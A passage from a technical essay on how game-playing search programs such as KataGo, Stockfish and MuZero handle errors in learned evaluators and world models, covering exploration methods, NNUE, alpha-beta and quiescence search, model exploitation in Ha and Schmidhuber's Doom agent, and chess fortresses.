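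KataGo's openings are also partly random. On a full-size board, it plays an average of about 14 opening moves directly from the policy, without search. In 5 percent of games, it also picks three to ten random moves at an early point, evaluates each once and plays the best. In 2.5 percent of positions, it tries an alternative move and searches the position that follows. The value target for that position is the search's estimate, so any error the search doesn't correct also enters the target.

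Wu thought these measures probably had little effect on strength and used them mainly to make KataGo better at analysing human games. In a later test on Connect Four, the measures improved AlphaZero's learning only slightly.

That test comes from *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023), which also introduces a more direct remedy called Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions and starts many of its training games from them. Depending on the version, the archive holds positions from earlier games or positions that the search examined, including ones that were never reached in play. Those unplayed positions can then receive game results too.

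In 9×9 Go, the four versions won 75 to 80 percent of games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64 to 67 percent at the end. In Connect Four, they won 48 to 58 percent halfway through and 59 to 64 percent at the end. Trudeau and Bowling also measured the average squared difference between the network's value and the game result. The table compares AlphaZero with two versions that keep only recent positions.

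| Program | Connect Four, played positions | Connect Four, searched positions | 9×9 Go, played positions | 9×9 Go, searched positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Go-Exploit, archive of played positions | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Go-Exploit, archive of searched positions | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

The errors look smaller on searched positions only because the games from those positions contained no random moves, which made their results easier to predict. Both versions of Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero in each column, and both improved on it by a larger percentage on searched positions. But each network predicted the results of games between copies of itself, so an error that neither side punishes would not show up in the figures.

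Along with broader coverage, a larger number of independent game results may have contributed to the improvement. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many from the same number of training moves, and its value network had about twice as many independent results to learn from. Archiving searched positions helped more than archiving played ones in Connect Four, but not clearly in 9×9 Go.

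Developers can also choose the starting positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes self-play games that began from positions in one hard Go problem, including many solutions that people had tried. From these games alone, KataGo learned which moves worked. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a 9×9 network trained further on varied positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged. KataGo's later training on ring-shaped groups follows the same approach. This can correct errors that ordinary self-play does not, but only after someone has found them.

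### Does the training loop need a tree search?

Two papers from September 2026 test how much search self-play training needs. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network without tree search. Their program looks one move ahead, trains the network's value for each position towards the value of the best next position, and usually plays the move that leads there. In Connect Four and Hex, it plays a random move 30 percent of the time.

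This corrects the traced error differently. After Black's losing move, the program evaluates all of White's replies. If the network's value for the refutation is −0.9 for Black, the training target for the overrated position immediately becomes −0.9, even if White then plays another move. If the network's value for the refutation is also wrong, the target repeats the error until corrections propagate back from finished games.

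All 20 training runs in each of Connect Four and 7×7 Hex remained stable, although this method could amplify errors because every target is the highest of several estimates and the network learns from its own output. The networks' values were closer to the true values than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 simulations per move.

The comparison favours the new method because many of the test positions came from random play, which AlphaZero rarely encounters in training, and because AlphaZero's value network learns to predict the results of its own games rather than those of perfect play. But when Boige and colleagues put the new value network into AlphaZero's search and kept AlphaZero's policy, the program also made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent.

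Looking only one move ahead, the program lost narrowly to AlphaZero with 512 simulations in Connect Four and clearly beat it in Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than an AlphaZero-type program with 200 simulations. That AlphaZero-type program became stronger when its search used the first program's value network instead of its own. The experiments didn't include full-size Go or chess.

One hypothesis is that the value network's errors don't build up because the two players' interests are opposed. An overestimate for Black is an underestimate for White one move earlier, so the errors may alternate in sign. This hypothesis was proposed without being tested.

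*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* kept full search in self-play training, and its attempts to reduce the search mostly failed. KataGo's mixture of short and full searches did not help in chess. The short searches took 43 percent of the search work but produced no training examples for the policy network, and chess games are short enough that the value network already had plenty of game results to train on.

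The developer then trained a controller to give each position only as much search as it seemed to need. The resulting visit shares were closer to those of a very deep search than the shares from a uniform budget were. Yet the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* suggests that the easy positions, which received little search, added little to what the policy already predicted. A gentler method that skipped about 14 percent of the search had no measurable effect on strength.

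The two papers' results are compatible because their programs learn different things from search. AlphaZero's policy learns by imitating the search, so it learns nothing from a search that only repeats its prior. Boige and colleagues' program has no policy network, and in small games its value network learned well enough from looking one move ahead.

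## Stockfish: deep alpha-beta search over a small network

Of the strong programs, Stockfish should be the most likely to exploit its own evaluator's errors, because it lacks two of the protections described so far. It has no policy network, and it backs up evaluations by minimax, so a wrong score is never averaged with others. Its network is also much smaller than AlphaZero's, and its search covers far more positions. In 2017, Silver and colleagues measured 80,000 positions per second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million. If its network badly overrated one position in 1,000, the search would reach half a million of those positions every second.

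### A network built for constant updating

Stockfish uses a type of network called NNUE, which comes from shogi. Nasu designed it in *EUNN* (2018) to replace the formulas in most top shogi programs, which added up a learned weight for every arrangement of three pieces on the board. Such a sum is quick to compute, but it can't directly represent that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. A neural network can, but the large ones used in Go were too slow without graphics processors.

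NNUE's input is a list of yes-or-no facts, each combining the square of a player's king with the type and square of one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f6". According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), Stockfish's first network had 41,024 inputs. At most 30 are true at once, one for each piece other than the kings.

Each input has its own column of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the true inputs, and the program stores the resulting 256 numbers in what programmers call the accumulator. After a move, it only has to correct them:

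new accumulator = old accumulator − columns of facts no longer true + columns of facts newly true

A knight move makes one fact false and another true, so the program subtracts one column and adds one. If the knight captures a piece, the program also subtracts that piece's column. A king move takes more computation because every fact on that player's list includes the king's square. The program keeps one accumulator for each player's king and passes both to the later layers.

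Those later layers are tiny. In Nasu's shogi network they have 17,440 weights in total, compared with about 32 million in the first layer. The weights are small integers, and an ordinary processor can handle many of them with one instruction.

Alpha-beta search usually needs the score of one position to choose the next one to examine, so it can't easily collect the large batches that make graphics processors efficient. NNUE scores a single position in less than a microsecond, according to the Stockfish FAQ. In a test reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, switching off the accumulator updates cut the speed from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million and lowered playing strength by about 68 Elo points.

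The latest release, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which appeared in January 2026. Stockfish 18 introduced network inputs for threats between pieces, and the new network, SFNNv16, adds inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers also removed a second, smaller network because it had done badly in some positions. They say that Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships, but their announcement gives no scores. Stockfish had come first in the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) nine times in a row by the release of Stockfish 17 in 2024.

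### Alpha-beta on a small tree

Suppose White can play A or B, and the search looks two half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). Black has two replies to A, which score +0.3 and +0.5 for White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +0.3. The search then turns to B, and the first reply it examines scores −0.1. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −0.1, which is less than A, and the search drops B without examining the other replies.

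With 30 legal moves per position, a full search six half-moves deep ends in 729 million positions. Alpha-beta can find the same value by evaluating as few as 53,999 of them if it always examines the best move first.

Alpha-beta returns the same value as plain minimax, so it offers no more protection against evaluation errors. As in the refutation example, an overestimate is unlikely to reach the root, because White's move needs a high score against every black reply. If Black has 30 replies at each of three turns, White's move needs high scores in 27,000 final positions after six half-moves.

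### Quiescence search

If the search stopped at a fixed depth, minimax would constantly exploit one kind of evaluation error. Suppose the last half-move in a line is White's queen taking a pawn that another pawn protects. White has won a pawn, but Black can now take the queen. An evaluator that counts the material at this point overrates White's position, and a search can often find a line that ends just after a capture by the side it is choosing a move for.

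Quiescence search continues such lines until the captures are over. The player to move can either accept the evaluator's score or make a capture:

value = the higher of the evaluator's score and the best −(value after a capture)

In the example, with a queen worth nine pawns, Black can accept a score of −1 or take the queen for +8. The position is therefore worth −8 to White, and the main search rejects White's capture with the queen. Black can accept the score because players don't normally have to capture.

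The network then only needs to be accurate in fairly quiet positions. Nasu's software also used quiescence search in training, so the network learned from the kind of position it would score. The main search and the network still have to handle slower threats, such as a plan to trap a piece in five moves.

### Pruning instead of a policy network

The Stockfish FAQ estimates that a search of every move would reach a depth of eight to ten half-moves. Stockfish reaches 50 by leaving out most of the tree. It searches to depth one, then two, then three, and each round helps it decide which moves to examine first in the next. Three sets of rules then shape the tree:

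- **Pruning** skips moves that look bad, though a later round may come back to them.
- **Reductions** search doubtful moves less deeply, and go deeper only if the result is better than expected.
- **Extensions** search forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply than the rest.

At depth 50, Stockfish considers an average of about 1.5 moves per position. Newer versions also search more selectively. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 reaches depth 49 after searching 357 million positions, while Stockfish 10 needs 338 times as many.

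These rules do part of what the policy network does, and they too can make the search miss good moves. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate. At depth 30, the program scored the position as almost three pawns in Black's favour. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate is 30 half-moves away, but Stockfish found it only at depth 37 because its rules had delayed the search of the right branch.

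One test in *Useful data* helps show whether narrowing the search also protects it from overrated moves. The MultiPV setting makes Stockfish work out a full line for each of its best few moves instead of only the best one. With the depth fixed at 18, searching two moves added 46 Elo points and searching five added 64. With the time fixed, searching two moves lowered the rating by 97 points and searching five lowered it by 235.

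At equal depth, then, the wider search played better. It should have played worse if narrowing the search kept the program from choosing overrated moves, so narrowing seems mainly to save time, at least at the root. MultiPV doesn't widen the search deeper in the tree, so pruning there might still keep out some bad evaluations.

### Training on search scores

Stockfish's network learns to predict the result of a search. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) describes training it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. If a position looks good for White but a search finds that White loses a rook, the training target is the lower score. The network can then recognise some dangers without a search. The project's training software can also mix the result of the game into the target.

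Training targets from Stockfish's own search would pass on any error that the search had missed. The developers reduce this risk by using data from Leela Chess Zero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021. For Stockfish 19, the developers rescored hundreds of billions of positions with a strong Leela network. Leela's networks are much larger and learn by AlphaZero's method, so they are unlikely to make all the same errors as NNUE, though Stockfish may learn the errors they do make.

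### Fishtest

A network that predicts its targets more accurately doesn't necessarily make the program stronger. Stockfish's developers therefore test changes on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play the changed program against the current one. Short tests give each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and long tests give 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

Fishtest compares two hypotheses, for instance that a change adds nothing and that it adds two rating points. It keeps playing until the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Stockfish's *Releases* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when the developers doubled the width of one of the network's later layers from 16 to 32:

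| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 189,184 | 49,649 | 49,635 | Failed |
| Long | 37,902 | 9,833 | 9,509 | Passed |

The result at the longer search time corresponds to a gain of about three Elo points, and the developers adopted the network. A test of prediction accuracy would not have shown that the benefit depended on search time.

This method selects networks that work well under search. A network with rare traps like those in the earlier worked example might pass an accuracy test. But on Fishtest, the program would search millions of positions in every game, and if the search led it into the traps, it would lose games and the developers would reject the network.

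The developers also tune the search to their network. *Stockfish 18* (counterdepth, 2026), a summary of that release, describes correction history, which adjusts the network's scores during the search. When a deeper search gives a position a different score from the network's, Stockfish records the difference and applies part of it to positions that share features, such as the same pawn structure. Unlike averaging, correction history can reduce an error that neighbouring positions share, once a deeper search has revealed it in one of them.

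Stockfish's standard tests match it against another version of itself, often with almost the same network, so an error that neither side punishes loses no games, as in self-play training. These tests also provide little evidence about how the program behaves when someone leaves it to analyse a position for hours.

### Strength gained from the network and from time

SamCopeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that when NNUE arrived in August 2020, it beat Stockfish's handwritten evaluator by 93 Elo points in short games and by 89 in somewhat longer games with eight processor threads, even though the program searched only about half as many positions per second. The handwritten evaluator was about 250 points behind by the time the developers removed it in August 2023, according to the Stockfish wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

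More accurate evaluation therefore improved play more than doubling the speed would have. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives an example of what speed alone could miss. In one of the 2017 games against AlphaZero, Stockfish 8 detected no problem in its position after its 23rd move, but Stockfish 14 identifies a crucial mistake by Stockfish 8 in that game.

Extra time also helps. *Useful data* reports matches of about 72,000 games each, in which Stockfish 17's time stayed fixed and Stockfish 14 had between one and eight times as much. The table gives Stockfish 14's rating relative to Stockfish 17's. The unbalanced openings give one side an early advantage, which reduces the number of draws.

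| Stockfish 17's time and openings | Equal time | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s, unbalanced | −165 | −42 | −7 | +18 | 61 |
| 10 s, ordinary | −108 | −11 | +5 | +15 | 41 |
| 60 s, unbalanced | −164 | −88 | −63 | −46 | 39 |
| 60 s, ordinary | −72 | −19 | −12 | −7 | 21 |

Stockfish 14 did better with every increase in time. When it searches from the starting position, each doubling of the number of positions searched adds about two half-moves of depth. For games with unbalanced openings, that suggests a gain of roughly 30 Elo points per half-move in the short games and 20 in the long ones.

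In an older test, one version of Stockfish played itself, with one side given eight times as much time. The side with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. If deeper search had often led Stockfish to overrated positions, that side should have lost more than five games in 1,000. But both sides used the same evaluator, so the test would not reveal errors they shared.

Endgame tablebases provide a check that doesn't depend on the opponent's errors in the same way. Access to tablebases with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. By then, Stockfish's network and search handled these endings so well that knowing their exact outcomes rarely changed the result of a game.

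### Stockfish and Leela in the endgame

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, checked both programs' moves against tablebases for endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish chose a move that worsened the outcome in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones. Leela's policy network did so in 1.32 and 1.07 percent. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones.

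The researchers then let both programs search up to 400 positions in four endings where the two had clearly differed. Both made far fewer mistakes and the gap narrowed, but Leela stayed ahead.

This comparison understates Stockfish's strength. The researchers set it to a rating of 2,850, using an option meant to weaken the program. Since Stockfish has no policy network, its moves "without search" must also have come from a very shallow use of the evaluator. A search of 400 positions is tiny for Stockfish, which at 2017 speeds would have examined 350,000 in the time AlphaZero took for 400. The result fits the idea that a small network can be less reliable per position and still support very strong play, because the search makes up for it.

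### Which protections Stockfish can do without

Stockfish shows that neither a policy network nor averaging is necessary for deeper search to improve play. Its current network is a poor test of whether self-play training is necessary, because it learns from Leela, whose training used self-play and tree search.

The Stockfish of early 2020 is a better test because it had no neural network. Experts had written its evaluator by hand and tuned it on Fishtest. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that this Stockfish beat Leela, the reigning champion, by 53.5 to 46.5, with 23 wins to 16. So a program could reach the top level without a learned evaluator or AlphaZero-style self-play training.

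That version still had the exact rules, a search that considered the opponent's replies, quiescence search to settle exchanges, and years of selection by game results. The match can't show which of these it needed. Quiescence search addresses an error specific to games with captures, and Go programs work without it. Stockfish, AlphaZero and KataGo all use the exact rules and consider the opponent's replies, so comparing them can't show how well search would work without these features.

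## Planning when the rules of the environment are learned too

AlphaZero, KataGo and Stockfish can evaluate a position wrongly, but they compute the position after each move from the rules of the game. MuZero has to predict that position as well as its value. If its dynamics model wrongly predicts that a black move captures a group, none of the positions below that move in the tree can arise, so even a perfect value network would give the move a false score.

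A search over a learned model can therefore favour a bad move for two reasons. The network may overrate the position after the move, or the model may predict a position that the move doesn't produce. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, call the second problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to collect high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. (In this field, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, with or without a search.)

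### An agent that won only inside its model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a small game based on the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score is above 750.

Two networks learned from recordings of games played at random. One learned to compress each frame, and the other learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. A small controller then trained entirely within the predicted game, without playing the real one.

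In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that worked only inside the model. In some games it kept the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give two reasons why their controller exploited errors in the learned model. The controller reached situations that were unlike the recorded games and that the model predicted wrongly. The controller also received the model's hidden state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

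The remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random. At higher temperatures, the fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that depends on one precise false prediction works less often.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
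| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly inside the model but slightly below random play's 210 in the real game. The best controller was trained in a model that was harder to survive in than the real game. But at a temperature of 1.30, the added noise lowered the real score again.

The temperature that gave the highest score inside the model gave the worst result in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find out which temperature to use.

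They also built a car-racing agent that used its model differently. The controller trained on the real track, and the model only supplied it with information about the current frame and what was likely to follow. This agent averaged 906 points, enough to solve the task, compared with 632 without the predictive network. False predictions could make the controller drive badly, but they couldn't raise its score, because the points came from the real track.

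### When a model counts as exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

That is, the model ranks the policy that is worse in reality above the better one. An inaccurate model can still be safe by this definition. For example, a model that overstates the reward of every policy by the same amount still ranks them all correctly.

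When there are many policies to choose from, a learned model rarely avoids ranking some pair in the wrong order. The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, a model avoids reversing a pair only if it ranks all of them exactly as they rank in reality or is indifferent between all of them. It also finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of simpler policies.

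But the definition is so broad that a model counts as exploitable if it ranks two bad policies in the wrong order, even if planning with it always finds the best policy. The proofs therefore show only that a model's general accuracy doesn't guarantee that a search will do well. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a program can plan without exploiting the model in this sense.

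### Short plans and groups of models

*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes planning only a short way ahead as a common countermeasure in practice too, because it gives errors less time to accumulate. If a model has an independent 98 percent chance of predicting each step correctly, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting every step of a 5-step plan right, but only about 36 percent for a 50-step plan.

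Another approach is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The models tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a penalty:

score used for planning = average prediction − λ × spread of the predictions

The constant λ sets how cautious the planner is. In the following invented example, five models predict the total reward of each of two plans, the spread is the standard deviation of their predictions, and λ is 1.

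| Plan | Predictions | Average | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 40, 5, 8, 4, 3 | 12 | 14.1 | −2.1 |

A planner that used only the first model would estimate a value of 40 for the unfamiliar plan. Averaging the five models lowers the estimate to 12, which is still high enough for the planner to choose that plan. With the penalty, it chooses the familiar plan.

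Penalizing disagreement among the models resembles the standard remedy for the optimizer's curse, but it fails when all the models make the same mistake, because they agree and the penalty is small. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise say that models which estimate their own uncertainty help but don't fully solve the problem.

According to the survey, model exploitation is still a central concern for current agents, and methods that use the model's gradients are especially vulnerable. These methods calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward, then adjust the plan to increase that reward, so the model's errors directly shape the plan.

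*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent of this kind on the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. The predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, which is evidence that the agent was not exploiting errors on that task. *Dream-MPC* attributes this to the short planning horizon and to replanning at every step, and suggests using a group of models as a further safeguard. The comparison covers only one task, and the paper acknowledges that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

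### MuZero's three networks

MuZero also makes a new plan at every step, but it searches a tree instead of adjusting a single plan. Schrittwieser and colleagues divided its work among three networks, which they trained together:

- **The representation network** turns the real position, or the recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- **The dynamics network** takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
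- **The prediction network** takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

The search follows AlphaZero's procedure, except that the dynamics network replaces the rules.

For training, MuZero picks a position from a recorded game and feeds the dynamics network the next five actions from that game. At the starting position and after each action, it compares its predictions with what the record contains:

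loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps. In board games, the policy and value targets are the same as AlphaZero's. In Atari games, the value target is the reward from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the value after that.

This loss doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted the model to learn only what it needs to predict rewards, values and policies, so that it doesn't have to use capacity to represent the scenery of a video game.

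MuZero trains its model only on the actions it took. Its search also considers actions it has never tried in similar positions, where the model must generalise. Below the root, the search can include illegal moves, but the policy network learns to give them low probabilities because they never occur in recorded games.

MuZero's search also lacks the error-free results that AlphaZero's search gets when it reaches the end of a game. It never uses the rules to check whether a game is over, so it can continue past the end, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. Even an unlimited search would therefore find only the best play according to the learned model.

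### More search than in training

Despite this, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested how both programs improved with longer searches. MuZero had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and they let it search for up to 10 seconds, or about 80,000 simulations if the speed stayed the same.

MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero over this whole range. If its search had increasingly exploited errors in the learned rules, MuZero should have fallen behind AlphaZero, which had the exact rules.

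The result was different in Atari. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score over 57 games rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100 per move, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. The policy network also played well by itself, so search had less to improve.

The lack of an opponent in one-player games may matter too. In Go, a false prediction that favours Black is bad for White, so the search will choose moves for White that avoid it, if it can find them. In a one-player game, there are no opposing moves to steer the search away from a false prediction of high reward.

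### Where the model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's errors directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two tasks, Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft. They trained another 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the sequence actually earned.

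When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the predictions were almost exact for the next few steps. The errors grew as the sequence got longer, even when it was no longer than the sequences used in training.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

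A model from early in training was also bad at evaluating the policy that the same agent would learn later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how much search can help, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't rate it as better.

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran searches with the learned model and with the true one. Each search used either MuZero's policy prior or equal priors for all actions. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that value errors wouldn't affect the comparison. With the learned model, the results were:

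| Environment | Equal priors | Policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, far below the true model | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

If the prior only saves computation, a search with equal priors should catch up as its budget grows. With the true model, the gap between search with the prior and search with equal priors shrank quickly. With the learned model it did not, and it was also larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

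In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the policy prior kept the search on actions similar to the agent's own, where the learned model's predictions had smaller errors. Their experiments don't show whether the prior also protects against a bad value network, and they covered only one-player environments, two of them very simple.

### What planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the value network's part in this. They first measured how much MuZero gains from search at each stage, using eight tasks that included 9×9 Go, video games, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0 percent is an untrained policy's performance and 100 percent is full MuZero's.

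| Where MuZero used deeper search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, in training only) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the test | 100% |

MuZero benefited from search mostly during training. Searching at test time added little in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in a task with a two-part pendulum. Even in Go, a search two steps deep was enough to train a reasonably strong policy, so MuZero's success doesn't require its model to predict accurately many steps ahead.

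In a test that did not include Go, raising the test-time budget to 625 simulations reduced the median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the normal budget. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator produced only small gains in most tasks. In Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

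The researchers then removed the prior by using breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the true simulator and the value network was the only learned part it relied on. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, looking at each action once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without search.

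Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. If so, this is evidence that a prior can protect a search from value errors even when the rules are exact. But a single step in Sokoban may also change the true value so little that small random errors decide the choice.

Choosing by value alone can still work. The program built by Boige and colleagues does so in small games, but its value network trained on games played that way. MuZero's value network trained on games guided by a policy and a search, so breadth-first search applied it to positions that its training rarely covered.

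In a test on a simplified version of Pac-Man, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. With the learned model, performance improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator, it began to fall at 3,125. The simulator's rules were exact, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute that decline to errors in the value and policy networks. More search therefore made play worse even when the model had no errors, though this was a one-player game played in mazes the networks had never seen.

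More varied training can reduce this problem. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. MuZero did better than a similar agent without a model or planning, and better still when it was also trained to predict future observations or hidden states. These additions helped less on new tasks with different rewards.

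### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's search tree. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five stones in a row wins) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen.

In the two board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few predicted moves and were blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even before the model had predicted anything.

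The researchers next compared the network's values for predicted positions with its values for the real positions. In Go, single predictions became less accurate further ahead, but the average over 15 or 30 successive positions had a much smaller error, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. These lengths match the average depths of search trees with 400 and with more than 10,000 simulations. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors mostly went in one direction but stayed within a limited range.

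This may explain why MuZero's search tolerates a flawed model in Go, but the measurement favours MuZero. It followed moves from real games, where He and colleagues found the model most reliable. A search also returns more often to branches that look good, including overrated ones, so errors may cancel less well in a search tree than along a recorded game. The comparison used the network's own values, so it left out any error that the network also makes on the real board.

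Guei and colleagues also examined positions past the end of a game. In one Gomoku tree, White completed five in a row in the search after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Such values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. Larger trees contained a larger share of these positions.

In a final test, the programs kept getting stronger in Go and Gomoku as the search budget grew. The Pong score stayed optimal, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. These networks were small and had trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move, so the decline may begin at a different point in larger programs.

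### How much staying near trained play protects MuZero

The policy prior keeps MuZero's search close to its past play, where its model is most accurate, but this effect weakens as the search grows. MuZero partly offsets this by giving the prior more weight in longer searches, raising the constant c from about 1.3 at 800 simulations to 2.9 at 80,000. With these values of c, under the earlier rule for two legal moves, a move with a tiny prior needs a value lead of about 0.09 at 800 simulations but only 0.02 at 80,000, on a scale from 0 to 1.

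In Go, MuZero still kept pace with AlphaZero at the larger budget, so the prior's influence at the root is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may be fairly accurate even for moves to which the policy gives low probability, White's replies may block false gains for Black, or averaging may remove many of the errors. The published tests don't separate these effects, and He and colleagues didn't test Go.

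MuZero is also protected by playing the real game, whereas the Doom controller could rely on a false prediction throughout its training. MuZero starts each search from the real position, so a false prediction in one search can't carry over into the starting point of the next. If a false prediction leads to a bad move, the record of what happened becomes training data that can correct the model. As with overrated positions in self-play, this mainly corrects errors that change the program's moves.

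Both protections are weaker when the program faces situations unlike those in its training. The new Pac-Man mazes created such situations by changing the environment. In a two-player game, an opponent can create them by playing moves that rarely occur in training. The search then starts from an unfamiliar position, however closely it follows the prior. None of these studies tested MuZero against an opponent trained to play such moves.

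## Fortresses and closed positions that chess engines misjudge

Even though chess engines search using the exact rules, they can misjudge some positions at any practical depth. The best-known examples are fortresses, defensive setups that the stronger side can't break despite its extra material. The position is a draw with correct play, but an engine may score it as an easy win.

### A fortress against three bishops

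In a position devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns:

| Side | King | Other pieces | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (to move) | e2 | none | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | a6 | queen a5, rooks a4 and b5, bishops e5, f4 and g3 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares. White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't attack them, and White's king is safe if it stays on light squares too. The game is therefore a draw unless White frees Black's pieces by capturing a rook or pushing the c-pawn.

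Searching deeper doesn't reveal the draw. After the kings and bishops have made 20 half-moves, Black is still a queen, two rooks and three bishops ahead. An evaluator that overrates this advantage makes the same error in every position the search reaches, so neither minimax nor averaging removes it.

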